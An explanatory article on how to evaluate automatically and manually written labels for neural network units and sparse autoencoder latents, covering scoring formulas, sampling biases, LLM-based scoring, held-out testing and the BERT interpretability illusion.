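Cosine similarity resembles correlation but does not subtract the averages, so it changes if a unit's activations all shift up or down. Oikarinen and colleagues have reservations about relying on it. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises the trade-off between precision and recall over many thresholds. One of the two inconclusive formulas, which passed with some settings and failed with others, is closely related to the one that *CLIP-Dissect* uses to choose labels.

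The results were nearly identical when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random additions with real broader categories, such as the group of animals to which a species belongs, which may better resemble the mistakes people make. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a formula that detects crude errors can still miss subtle ones.

Another test compared the formulas on units with known functions, such as the final neurons of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. A good formula should give higher scores to correct pairings of unit and label than to incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores close to 0, correlation scored highest, at 0.88. F1 and IoU scored 0.81, recall 0.67, correlation with top-and-random sampling 0.66, and rank correlation 0.09.

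### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Most of the failing formulas work well enough when a unit is active often. In the simulations, every formula except recall detected the extra labels if the unit was active on more than 10% of inputs. But many units, especially the latents of sparse autoencoders, are active far less often.

Accuracy, the share of all inputs on which label and activation agree, is misleading for the "legal terms" unit. The label's accuracy is 98% (980,800 of 1,000,000 inputs), but a label that fitted no sentence at all would reach 99.9%, because the unit is inactive on nearly everything. Balanced accuracy is meant to correct this by averaging the accuracy on active inputs (0.90) and on inactive inputs (0.98), but it is still 0.94 for this label, whose F1 is 0.09.

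Now suppose a label fits exactly the 1,000 sentences that activate the unit, and someone adds 1,000 wrong sentences to that set. Precision would fall from 1 to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67. Balanced accuracy would fall only to 0.9995, because the 1,000 errors are about 0.1% of the 999,000 inactive sentences. That drop is too small to count even under the lenient rule of 0.001.

The difference in mean activation has the opposite problem: it can score a label that covers half of what a rare unit does as well as one that covers all of it. The metric subtracts the unit's average activation on inputs that do not fit the label from its average on inputs that do. If we remove the label from a random half of the inputs it correctly marks, the average over the remaining half stays about the same. The removed inputs join a huge group of inactive ones and barely change that group's average.

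### Top-and-random sampling

Correlation passes both tests when it uses all inputs or a uniform random sample of them. OpenAI's pipeline for GPT-2 XL and Bricken and colleagues instead used top-and-random sampling, in which half of the inputs are top-activating examples and half are drawn at random from the dataset. This saves money, because a uniform sample would usually have to be large to include any input that activates a rarely active unit. But it also leaves out most of the inputs that could show a label is wrong.

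Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. When they doubled the number of inputs the label fitted, the score dropped for only 60% of real units. In the example of legal terms, 19,100 of the 1,000,000 sentences are false positives, which fit the label but leave the unit inactive. A random draw of 25 sentences has a 62% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none and the label fits all 25 top sentences, the correlation will be close to 1. Even with one false positive in the sample, it would be about 0.96 if activations count as on or off, whereas it is 0.20 over the full million sentences.

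Top-and-random sampling therefore behaves much like recall, and a high score from it gives little protection against a label that is too broad.

### Tests built on generated inputs

Another way to get inputs that fit a label is to generate them. *COSY* (2024), a framework for judging labels of image units, uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures from the label, runs them through the network and compares the unit's activations with those on a set of control pictures. This works well for finding false positives. If the label is "animal" but the unit responds only to pets, it won't activate on generated pictures of bears.

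However, the test does little to penalise a label that is too narrow. For the same unit, the label "dog" would produce only pictures of dogs, all of which activate it. Some control pictures may show cats and activate the unit strongly, but the test does not count this heavily against the label. In the terms of the two tests, the list of marks already has labels missing, because it covers only the pictures the generator made. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that such tests favour labels that are too narrow, and advise against relying on them alone.

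Generated text has the same bias. If EleutherAI's "stop" latent had the label "stop after don't", a language model would write sentences with "don't stop", and the test would never show that the latent also activates on "won't stop". Generated inputs are most useful alongside a sample of inputs that activate the unit, because the sample checks recall and the generated inputs do not.

### Scores from language models: simulation, detection and fuzzing

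Marking thousands of passages by hand for every unit is too expensive, so in work on text a language model, called the scorer, usually does it. The scorer receives the label but not the activations. Paulo and colleagues compare several scoring tasks, and these three are the most widely used. Their cost estimates are for 100,000 latents, with 100 passages each and Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer.

| Score | The scorer's task | Estimated cost |
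|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation at every token | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Detection | Pick out the passages that activate the unit | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the unit | $676 |

The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. OpenAI introduced it with its labels for GPT-2 XL. Detection and fuzzing reduce the task to yes-or-no questions, which a cheaper model can answer. Paulo and colleagues justify this for sparse autoencoders by pointing out that a latent is inactive on nearly all text, so most of the variation in its activation is between zero and nonzero.

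In EleutherAI's version of detection, the scorer received 50 passages that activated the latent, five from each tenth of its activation range, mixed with 20 random passages that did not. For fuzzing, it received 70 activating passages with some tokens highlighted. The highlighted tokens were the activating ones in 50 of these passages and random ones in the other 20.

Fuzzing and detection reveal different errors. Suppose a latent activates on the word "bank" only in articles about rivers, and its label is "the word bank". The scorer will do well at fuzzing, where it only has to find the right token in passages that are already about rivers. It will do worse at detection if the inactive passages include some about finance. With the label "articles about rivers", it will do worse at fuzzing, because the label identifies the passages but not the token. This is why Paulo and colleagues recommend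 using more than one score.

They also compared the scores with human judgements of 81 labels, based on 700 passages. Rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. These correlations are weak evidence about precision, because the raters judged how well a label described individual passages, and an overly broad label can describe each of them correctly.

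When EleutherAI looked at individual latents in fuzzing, the scorer generally failed to recognise passages with the wrong tokens highlighted, even though the wrong tokens were random. A score depends on the scorer as well as the label, and smaller models give lower scores to the same labels. In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same scorer and sampling.

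### Balanced samples hide low precision

Detection includes inactive passages, so it can in principle measure precision as well as recall, but it uses far too few of them relative to how often they occur. In one set of experiments, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages for each latent. Suppose a scorer applies the "legal terms" label perfectly to a sample of this kind. It will classify about 90 of the 100 active sentences correctly. About two of the 100 inactive sentences will contain legal terms, and it will wrongly classify those as active. Accuracy will be 94%. Precision will be 90 / 92, or 0.98, within the sample, but it is 0.045 across all million sentences.

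Using F1 instead of accuracy does not help, since F1 on this sample would also be about 0.94. The score has to be calculated with the real proportions of active and inactive inputs. A researcher who knows how often the unit is active can restore those proportions by scaling each half of the sample to its true size. Here, 90% of 1,000 active sentences is 900, and 1.9% of 999,000 inactive ones is about 19,000, so precision is again roughly 0.045.

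That correction relies heavily on the 1.9%, which is hard to estimate from 100 sentences. About one sample in seven would contain no false positives, making precision appear perfect. A larger random sample of inactive inputs helps, but it is more efficient to search for inputs that fit the label and check how many activate the unit. EleutherAI also experimented with passages that activate similar latents, which are harder than random text to distinguish from passages that activate the latent being scored.

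Scores can also vary with activation strength. The labels that Paulo and colleagues wrote from top examples alone were good at ruling out non-activating passages, but did worst on weakly activating ones. A test that used only strong activations would have hidden this, so results are worth reporting separately for each level of activation.

### The scores of OpenAI's labels

OpenAI's 2023 labels for GPT-2 XL neurons mostly scored poorly, even under top-and-random sampling. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the method, reports an average simulation score of 0.147 in layer 10. About 98.5% of neurons scored below 0.718.

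One way OpenAI raised the scores was to have GPT-4 suggest possible counterexamples to its label, then revise the label after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Larger models also wrote better labels, though OpenAI noted that even GPT-4's were worse than those written by people. Newer models may have closed that gap, since labels by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as human ones in Paulo and colleagues' tests on sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders' latents also scored much higher than neurons, so the low scores in 2023 were probably partly due to the neurons themselves, many of which have no short, accurate description.

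### Huang and colleagues' test of the best labels

Roughly 1,700 of OpenAI's labels, the best 0.6%, scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues drew 300 of these at random to test whether the high scores were warranted.

Huang and colleagues built two sets of sentences for each label. For the first, which measured precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each into a sentence. Precision was the share of these sentences in which the neuron activated. For the second, which measured recall, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fitted the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and excluded the mistakes and ambiguous cases.

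Average precision was 0.64, average recall 0.50 and average F1 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real labels were informative. But on average, half of what activated a neuron did not fit its label, and the neuron was inactive in more than a third of the sentences that did fit. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated in a sentence about a music class on Wednesday, but not in one about shopping on Thursday. It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

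Huang and colleagues explain the gap with a hypothetical neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001", so half of the label is wrong. OpenAI's score used ten text excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. If "2001" appears in one excerpt in 1,000, the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%, so the label will almost always receive a perfect score.

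Among the 300 labels, the simulation score didn't predict F1 (the correlation was −0.1). This is partly because Huang and colleagues sampled only labels that scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is usually weaker over a narrow range than over the full one. The result shows that a label scoring 0.95 is no more reliable than one scoring 0.82, but a label scoring 0.1 could still be worse than either.

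The figures also depend on two design choices. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active, however weak, which lowers recall for a neuron whose label fits only its strong activations. The 20 words from GPT-3.5 were probably typical examples of each concept, and precision might differ on unusual ones. Neither choice would justify the simulation score, which is supposed to measure how well a label predicts activations in general.

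Huang and colleagues also tested groups of neurons, in case several neurons with similar labels shared a concept. For each label, they trained a simple classifier on the activations of the 16 neurons whose labels were closest to it in meaning, and F1 rose to 0.73. A classifier trained on 16 random neurons from one layer reached 0.69, so a good F1 with that many neurons is hardly any evidence for the labels. They also tested whether the network uses the neurons as labelled, and found little sign that it does.

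### A crowdsourced study of the full range

People can rate a label against the full range of a neuron's activations, but the simple way of doing this is very expensive. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues estimate that marking all 50,000 images of a dataset would cost about $600 for one neuron and one label, and around $1 million for a few thousand neurons. They cut the cost about fortyfold with two techniques, which they then used to compare five labelling methods.

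One technique is importance sampling, which means drawing informative inputs more often and giving each of them less weight. For a rare concept, most images neither show the concept nor activate the neuron, so they contribute little to the correlation. The researchers first estimated how well each image fitted the label using SigLIP, a model that scores how well images match text and takes little compute to run. They then drew 80% of the sample with probability proportional to each image's expected contribution to the correlation, and the other 20% uniformly to guard against SigLIP's mistakes. An image that was ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counted for a tenth as much, which keeps the estimate unbiased. This cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

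The other technique deals with errors by the raters, who were wrong about 23% of the time. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, a rater with that error rate would wrongly mark it as present in about 230 of the others. The researchers therefore combined the ratings using Bayes' rule, starting from a low probability that the concept is present. If that probability is 5%, two "yes" ratings out of three raise it to only 15%, and three raise it to 66%. A majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present in both cases. In the main analysis, SigLIP's estimate for each image replaced the fixed 5%.

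The study covered 100 random neurons from each of two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Each neuron had five labels, which made 1,000 pairs of neuron and label. Three raters judged each of 180 images per pair, at a total cost of $2,160. The table shows the average correlation for each method, with and without SigLIP's estimates in the combined ratings.

| Method | How it produces a label | With SigLIP | Ratings only |
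|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Finds the concept that best predicts activations over their whole range | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Picks a word, mainly from strongly activating images | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| INVERT | Searches a list of concepts marked by people | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| MAIA | A language model runs experiments on the neuron | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| DnD | A language model writes it, mainly from strongly activating images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

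Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, but in this comparison it could use only one. *Beyond Top Activations* says it still did best because it was the only method tested that considers the whole range of activations. The two methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, apparently because they focus on strongly activating images, which makes their labels too narrow, and because their labels vary more in quality.

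The evidence that Linear Explanations ranks first is weaker than the main scores suggest. It used SigLIP to choose its labels, so including SigLIP's estimates in the ratings may favour it. Without those estimates, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant for either classifier (p = 0.06 and p = 0.43). Oikarinen and Weng also developed the top two methods.

The low scores are better supported than the ranking. The best average correlation was only 0.21, which means that a label accounts for about 4% (0.21 squared) of the variation in a neuron's activation. Rater errors lower these figures somewhat, and a single concept may not fully describe a neuron that responds to several things. All 200 units were neurons in late layers of image classifiers. Sparse autoencoder latents tend to respond to fewer things, so they might well score higher.

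## Testing a label on examples it was not written from

Scoring a label on the inputs that produced it is circular, even with a good scoring formula. A fair test uses held-out examples, meaning inputs not used to write or choose the label.

### What to hold out

Examples that the labeller saw when writing a label can't provide an independent test of it. The same is true of examples used to choose between candidate labels or improve the wording of one, though this is easier to overlook. When OpenAI had GPT-4 revise its labels after seeing how neurons responded to possible counterexamples, those counterexamples became part of the labelling data. A test set also becomes labelling data if a researcher looks at the results, rewords the label and runs the test again.

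The simplest protection is to divide the probing dataset into three parts before looking at any activations: one for writing labels, one for choosing among them and one for a single final test. Each document should go entirely into one part, because two passages from the same football report are hardly independent. Copies of a text should also go into the same part, because a copy of something the labeller has read is not a new example. Licence notices and agency news stories, for instance, appear word for word on many websites.

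A small test can miss frequent failures. A label that fails on one input in seven will still fit all 20 inputs of a test about 5% of the time. If a label fits 90 inputs out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 82% to 95%.

### Which fresh examples test which claim

Fresh examples can come from the top of the activation range, from the whole range, or from a search for inputs that fit or nearly fit the label. In the table, claim 1 is that the strongest inputs share a property, and claim 2 is that the property predicts the activation over all inputs.

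| Fresh examples | Mistakes they can reveal | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|
| Other top-activating examples | The theme fitted the first list by coincidence | 1 |
| Draws from the whole range of activation, including zero | The label fits strong activations but not weak ones | 2 |
| Inputs found or written to fit the label | The label is too broad | 2 |
| Near misses | The label is too narrow, or names something that merely accompanies the real cause | 2 |

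Checking a label against other top-activating examples takes the least work, but it is also the easiest test to pass. It would have made Bricken and colleagues' label for their Arabic latent look better than it is, because the label fits the latent's weaker activations less well. Sampling examples from the whole range of activations corrects this, provided that the researcher weights each activation level by how often it occurs. If the labelled property is rare, the researcher also needs to find or write inputs that fit the label.

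A near miss lacks the labelled property but has much of what usually comes with it. If the unit labelled "legal terms" actually responds to formal writing, a formal medical report is a near miss that will activate it. A chatty message about a subpoena fits the label in an unusual way but will not activate the unit. Testing either text distinguishes the two explanations better than testing another hundred contracts would. Researchers can't estimate recall from near misses, because they choose them for difficulty and not in proportion to how often they occur.

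None of these examples can test whether the network uses the unit for the labelled property (claim 3).

### How choosing the best label inflates its score

Suppose a language model suggests 20 candidate labels for a unit, and each has a true score of 0.30, meaning the score it would get on unlimited data. A researcher scores them on a sample that gives each score a standard error of 0.10, which is the typical size of the gap between a measured score and the true one. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the luckiest of 20 labels will on average land 1.87 standard errors above its true score:

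0.30 + 1.87 × 0.10 ≈ 0.49.

The researcher keeps this label and reports its score of 0.49, which is high by chance. On fresh data, its expected score is 0.30, the same as for the 19 rejected labels.

The inflation grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the amount of data. In the last column, the sample is four times as large, which halves the standard error.

| Candidate labels | Apparent score of the best | With four times the data |
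|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

Real candidate labels differ in quality, so choosing the top scorer is still worthwhile. If the true scores of the 20 labels vary around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the top scorer will appear to score about 0.56 and will get about 0.43 on fresh data, so half of its apparent lead over the average label was luck. The inflation is also smaller if all the labels are scored on the same inputs, because their errors then tend to rise and fall together.

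One fresh score for the winning label removes the bias. Scoring all 20 again and reporting the new best would bring it back.

### Scores on random text

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues scored labels for the latents of their sparse autoencoders on held-out text. GPT-4 wrote each label from five of the latent's 20 most activating text fragments. GPT-3.5 then used the label to predict activations in five other highly activating fragments and five random ones.

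This mixture might make prediction too easy, since activations are usually large in one half and small in the other. Cunningham and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring on random fragments alone. Scores fell significantly, but the latents still outscored the other kinds of unit in the comparison, especially in early layers, so the strong examples alone don't explain the original ranking.

It is harder to tell how much of the fall in scores was due to the labels. Labels written from top examples may describe weaker activations badly. But each score used only a few hundred tokens, and a random sample of that size usually contains no strong activation unless the latent activates very often. Cunningham and colleagues expected this to push scores below their true values. They also used only random fragments in which the latent's activation varied, which excluded text where it was inactive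 throughout. Random text is the right test of claim 2, as they point out, but only with a much larger sample.

### Labels tested on new images from a search engine

In several studies, one research group tests each label on images it looks up after writing the label. The labels come from concept induction, a search based on formal logic. It takes images that activate a neuron strongly, images that activate it weakly or not at all, and a list of the objects in each image. It searches a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories for the category, or pair of categories, that best separates the two groups of images.

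Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*. They described each of 29 neurons in a scene-classification network with a list of concepts, then downloaded about 200 Google images for each concept. Eleven neurons activated on more than 90% of the images for their concepts, and ten activated on fewer than 1%. The low rates are clear failures. The high rates are ambiguous because the study had no comparison images, and a neuron that activates on nearly every picture would pass with any label. Every neuron in the study had been active on more than half of the original images.

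Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, wrote labels from 1,370 images of scenes, then searched Google for up to about 200 new images per label. They set aside 20% of the new images for a separate statistical test and confirmed a label only if at least 80% of the rest activated the neuron. To add the missing comparison, they used the images retrieved for other neurons' labels.

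Of the layer's 64 neurons, 14 never activated. The method labelled the other 50, and 20 of these labels were confirmed. Every label correctly sorted 96% to 100% of the images used for labelling, but the share of new images that activated the neuron ranged from 0% to 100% across neurons.

| Label | Coverage on labelling images | New images of the label that activate the neuron | Other new images that do |
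|---|---|---|---|
| Shower stall, cistern | 0.995 | 100% | 53% |
| Central reservation | 0.986 | 96% | 85% |
| Crosswalk | 0.994 | 89% | 29% |
| Open fireplace, coffee table | 0.992 | 89% | 16% |
| Fire hydrant | 0.990 | 6% | 13% |
| Paper towels, jar | 0.999 | 0% | 1% |

For 11 of the 50 labels, the neuron activated less often on images of the labelled thing than on other images. Coverage did not reveal this because it is a form of accuracy, which can be high when the neuron is inactive on most images, even if the label fits the active ones poorly. The search also picks the best match from a huge number of categories, so some of its picks will have fitted a few active images by luck.

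The search engine may cause some failures. In the 2023 study, a search for "edifice" returned pictures of a watch with that name. The new images also differ in style from the originals, so the test changes the dataset as well as the examples. For example, most of the crosswalk images that failed to activate the crosswalk neuron were computer-generated, while the network was trained on photographs.

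The confirmation rule measures only precision and does not count how often the neuron activates on other images. Thirteen of the 20 confirmed neurons activated on more than half of the other images. The label "central reservation" might describe a neuron's strongest activations, but it cannot be a good account of when the neuron is active if 85% of unrelated images also activate it.

The threshold for counting a neuron as activated is also unclear. The tables define it as 80% of the neuron's maximum, but the numbers fit a threshold near zero much better. One neuron supposedly exceeded 80% of its maximum on 56% of the comparison images, yet its median activation on those images was 0.35, compared with an average of 2.52 on images of its label.

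The statistical test, the Mann-Whitney U test, uses the comparison images. It ranks all the images by activation and checks whether those that fit the label rank higher than chance would explain. It does not assume activations follow a normal distribution. Nineteen of the 20 confirmed labels passed at p < 0.05. The exception was "building", whose neuron activated on 81% of buildings and 73% of other images.

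A label can pass this test and still predict little. The label "slope" passed with p = 0.02, but the test statistic implies that a picture of a slope activates the neuron more than a comparison picture only about 60% of the time, when chance would be 50%. The test was also fairly easy, because the comparison pictures mostly showed unrelated things such as toilets and skyscrapers. Nobody tested the slope neuron on near misses such as flat fields.

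Dalal and colleagues put labels from other methods through the same procedure. It confirmed GPT-4's labels for 27 neurons and *CLIP-Dissect*'s for 8. They still rank concept induction first because its labels repeat less. 19 different labels from concept induction passed the final test, compared with 12 from GPT-4. Many of GPT-4's labels, such as "kitchen" and "bathroom", name the scenes that the network learned to classify. For judging a single label, the share of neurons with a confirmed label is more relevant than the variety of labels.

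Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the study with another image collection and another network. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these passed the Mann-Whitney test. One that failed was labelled "cars". The neuron activated on 95% of the final car pictures, which by itself would have made this one of the better labels, but it also activated on 73% of other pictures, and almost as strongly on average (1.59 against 1.66).

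Five of the 32 confirmed labels fell below the 80% mark on the final images, and all five had been between 80% and 85% before. Selection would produce this pattern, but the average activation rate across all 32 labels fell only from 91% to 89%. Sen Sarma and colleagues tried one label per neuron and measured it on about 80 images, so luck could inflate a label's score much less than if they had picked the best of 20 labels.

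*Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) uses the same test and also reports high activation rates on images that don't match the label. For example, a neuron labelled "bathtub" activated on every bathtub picture and on 52% of the others, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.00001).

### Whether people can predict activations from top examples

The best evidence that top-activating examples are informative comes from experiments in which people look at them and then predict a unit's response to new images. No one writes a label in these experiments, so they test only the examples that a label would be based on. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the examples were natural images. Guessing would give 50% in each task.

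| Task | With top examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which of two images strongly activates the unit (laboratory) | 92% | Close to 50% |
| The same task with online workers and nine networks | About 80% | Not tested |
| Choose which of two partly covered copies of an image activates the unit more | 67% | 60% |

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran a laboratory experiment, reported in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed ten people the nine images that activated a unit most and the nine that activated it least, with small adjustments so that each person saw different images. The participants then saw two new images and were asked to choose the one that also activated the unit strongly. They were right 92% of the time (±2 points), compared with 82% when they were shown synthetic images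 generated to maximise the activation.

The gap between 92% and roughly 50% is too large to explain by people reading themes into arbitrary collections of pictures, because such themes would not predict new images. The result also held in most layers of the network. In a second experiment, lay people did about as well as people who knew the technology. Participants also did almost as well on randomly chosen units as on units picked for being easy to interpret. They did better when they saw more examples, and with only one top image their accuracy was 73%.

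Participants still found some units hard, and for one unit only four of the ten chose correctly from natural images. The participants also had advantages over a written label. They could match colours and textures they might have struggled to put into words, and they saw the least activating images, which most labelling procedures leave out.

Borowski and colleagues designed the task to maximize performance. The new images were held out, but they came from the same extremes as the examples. Out of 50,000 images, the correct answer was always among the 110 that activated the unit most, and the wrong answer was among the 20 that activated it least. The experiment therefore strongly supports claim 1 but provides little evidence about the rest of the activation range.

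A later paper, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested whether people can tell which part of an image matters to a unit's activation. The researchers took an image that strongly activated the unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. The patch lowered the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Online workers had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

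Workers who saw nine natural top examples were right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw none, a small but statistically significant difference. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible, which requires no knowledge of the unit, was right 63% of the time. The two lead researchers, who knew the task well, improved from 62% without examples to 73% with them, so inattentive workers cannot explain the whole result.

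Top examples are less useful for identifying which part of an image a unit responds to, because the parts of a natural image tend to occur together. Dog pictures don't show whether the unit responds to the whole face or just the eyes, and a label such as "dogs" doesn't specify which. Covering parts of the image can answer this for a particular unit. The result is evidence about what in the input activates the unit (claim 2), not about how the network uses the unit.

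The largest of these studies, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), used the simpler task again. It tested 767 units from nine image networks and collected 76,000 answers that passed quality checks. Accuracy with natural examples was about 80%, and newer, larger networks were no easier to predict than the 2014 design that Borowski and colleagues had studied.

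For two of the networks, they then replaced the most strongly activating new images with images from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile, while keeping the same top examples as a guide. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and fell further at the lower ones. With synthetic examples, accuracy at the 99th percentile was close to chance. That percentile is still near the top of the range, since about 10,000 images in a collection of a million activate the unit more strongly.

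The harder task might be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its highest activations and something else at lower ones. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single smooth one. That does not fully answer the objection, because a unit that responds strongly to cats and more weakly to cars could also have a smooth distribution. But if units do respond this way, that is a reason to doubt labels based on the top examples.

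People's accuracy on the easy version did little to predict how far accuracy fell for a given unit. So a label that passes on held-out top examples still needs testing on examples that activate the unit less strongly, even if its theme looks clear in the top ones.

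## Repeating the finding on other data and in other training runs

Held-out examples usually come from the same dataset as the examples used to write the label, so a label can fit all of them and still be true only of that dataset. Repeating the procedure on a different kind of text is a stricter test. For labels of sparse autoencoder latents, a researcher can also train the autoencoder again.

### Neuron 221

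*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) compares text from different sources that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. The top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. Those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each list would support a confident label, but no obvious label fits all three.

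To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, a broader random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. BERT puts a special marker at the start of each sentence, and the last layer's 768 numbers for that marker can stand for the whole sentence. They treated each of these numbers as a neuron and also tried random directions in the same 768-dimensional space.

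Annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences from a single corpus. Some sets contained the top-activating sentences for a neuron or a random direction, and others contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each set and recorded a pattern if at least three sentences shared a property. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the set was top-activating or random.

| Sets of ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
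|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating for a neuron (25) | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top-activating for a random direction (33) | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Drawn at random (29) | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The gap between 80% and 14% means the annotators were mostly seeing real similarities. The patterns in top-activating sets were also stronger, covering about seven of the ten sentences on average, compared with five in random sets. So within one corpus, the strongest inputs usually shared a property, which is claim 1. But the property often changed with the corpus, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

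The top sentences for random directions in BERT were just as likely to have a common theme as those for neurons, even though nothing in BERT's design gives a random direction a special role. So a theme in a neuron's top sentences is not evidence that training gave that particular neuron a meaning.

The study was small. The counts for the separate corpora add up to 25, which suggests that 25 is the number of lists and that there were fewer distinct neurons. Annotators could also record several patterns for one list, so some of the 2.5 patterns per neuron may come from the same corpus. The results concern whole-sentence activations in the last layer of one early model, although an informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested the same problem there. They show that consistent, blindly judged patterns can fail to carry over to other text, but not how often this happens with the token-by-token units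 that researchers mostly label today.

### Why the pattern changes with the corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. One is that each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. A simple linear classifier could usually tell from the 768 numbers which corpus a sentence came from. If the corpora were towns on a map and the neuron measured how far north a sentence lies, each corpus's top sentences would lie at the northern edge of its town, and the northern edges of two towns need not look alike.

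This explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns themselves to the tendency of similar sentences to lie close together. A neuron's top sentences are often neighbours, so they resemble each other whatever the neuron measures. The researchers tested this by comparing the distances among a neuron's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the full space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two sets of distances averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without (p = 0.0004). The difference supports the explanation, but both scores are so low that closeness may account for only part of the effect.

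A few unusual sentences also appear on many lists. One Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 1% of Quora questions that lay farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places on the top-ten lists. Anyone labelling many neurons from that corpus would read some of the same sentences repeatedly. These outliers do not fully explain the illusion, however, because it persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

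The remaining cause is annotator error. The six annotators found between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction, so some saw patterns much more readily than others. Because they did not know which sets were random, this difference can't explain the gap between 80% and 14%, but it could affect which theme they write down.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a network can represent a concept:

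- A **global concept** becomes steadily more common as a unit's activation rises, whatever the text.
- A **dataset-level concept** does so only within one corpus.
- A **local concept** forms a cluster of similar inputs, but there is no direction along which it becomes steadily more common.

All three can produce a coherent list of top-activating examples. For instance, if mathematics is a local concept, a neuron's top ten sentences may all come from the mathematics cluster only because that cluster lies at the edge of the corpus. We could then infer little about the neuron's other activations from the label "mathematics".

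To see how many trends are global, the researchers used words as a rough stand-in for concepts. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences of a corpus by activation, divided them into five equal groups and counted how often a word appeared in each. A word had a trend if its count always rose or always fell from one group to the next. Among the Quora questions, for example, "quick" becomes steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rises. They tested 915 words that appeared at least 100 times in every corpus.

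| Corpora in which the word has a trend | Share of neuron-word pairs |
|---|---|
| One particular corpus | 23% to 30% |
| Two particular corpora | 7% to 11% |
| Three particular corpora | 3% to 4% |
| All four | 1.9% |

Five different counts can be ordered in 120 ways. One of these orders rises throughout and one falls throughout, so chance alone would produce a trend in one corpus 1.7% of the time, and in all four corpora for only about one pair in 13 million. Some pairs did have trends in all four, so BERT has some global directions. But only about one in 14 of the trends in a typical corpus belonged to such a pair, and in some of these pairs the trend reversed direction between corpora.

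The true share of global trends is probably higher than 1.9%. A word that occurs 100 times in a corpus appears only about 20 times per group, so chance can easily interrupt a real trend. Even so, the words with the most trends across all four corpora were common ones such as "can", "is" and "was", which are not the kind of theme people usually use as a label.

This test uses the whole range of activation, so it also shows that testing a label on weaker activations too is not enough. A label can describe a unit accurately at every activation level in Quora questions and still fail in novels.

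### Whether mixed corpora solve the problem

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* that their labels may avoid the illusion. They studied "next-token neurons" in GPT-2 and similar models. The output weights of such a neuron closely match one word, so its activation makes the model more likely to predict that word next. For each neuron, they found 20 top-activating prompts, then had GPT-4 describe when particular attention heads, which carry information between tokens, helped to activate the neuron.

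They expect consistent behaviour because their prompts came from the Pile, a mixture of code, books, academic writing and other text, and because a next-token neuron should promote the same word in any context.

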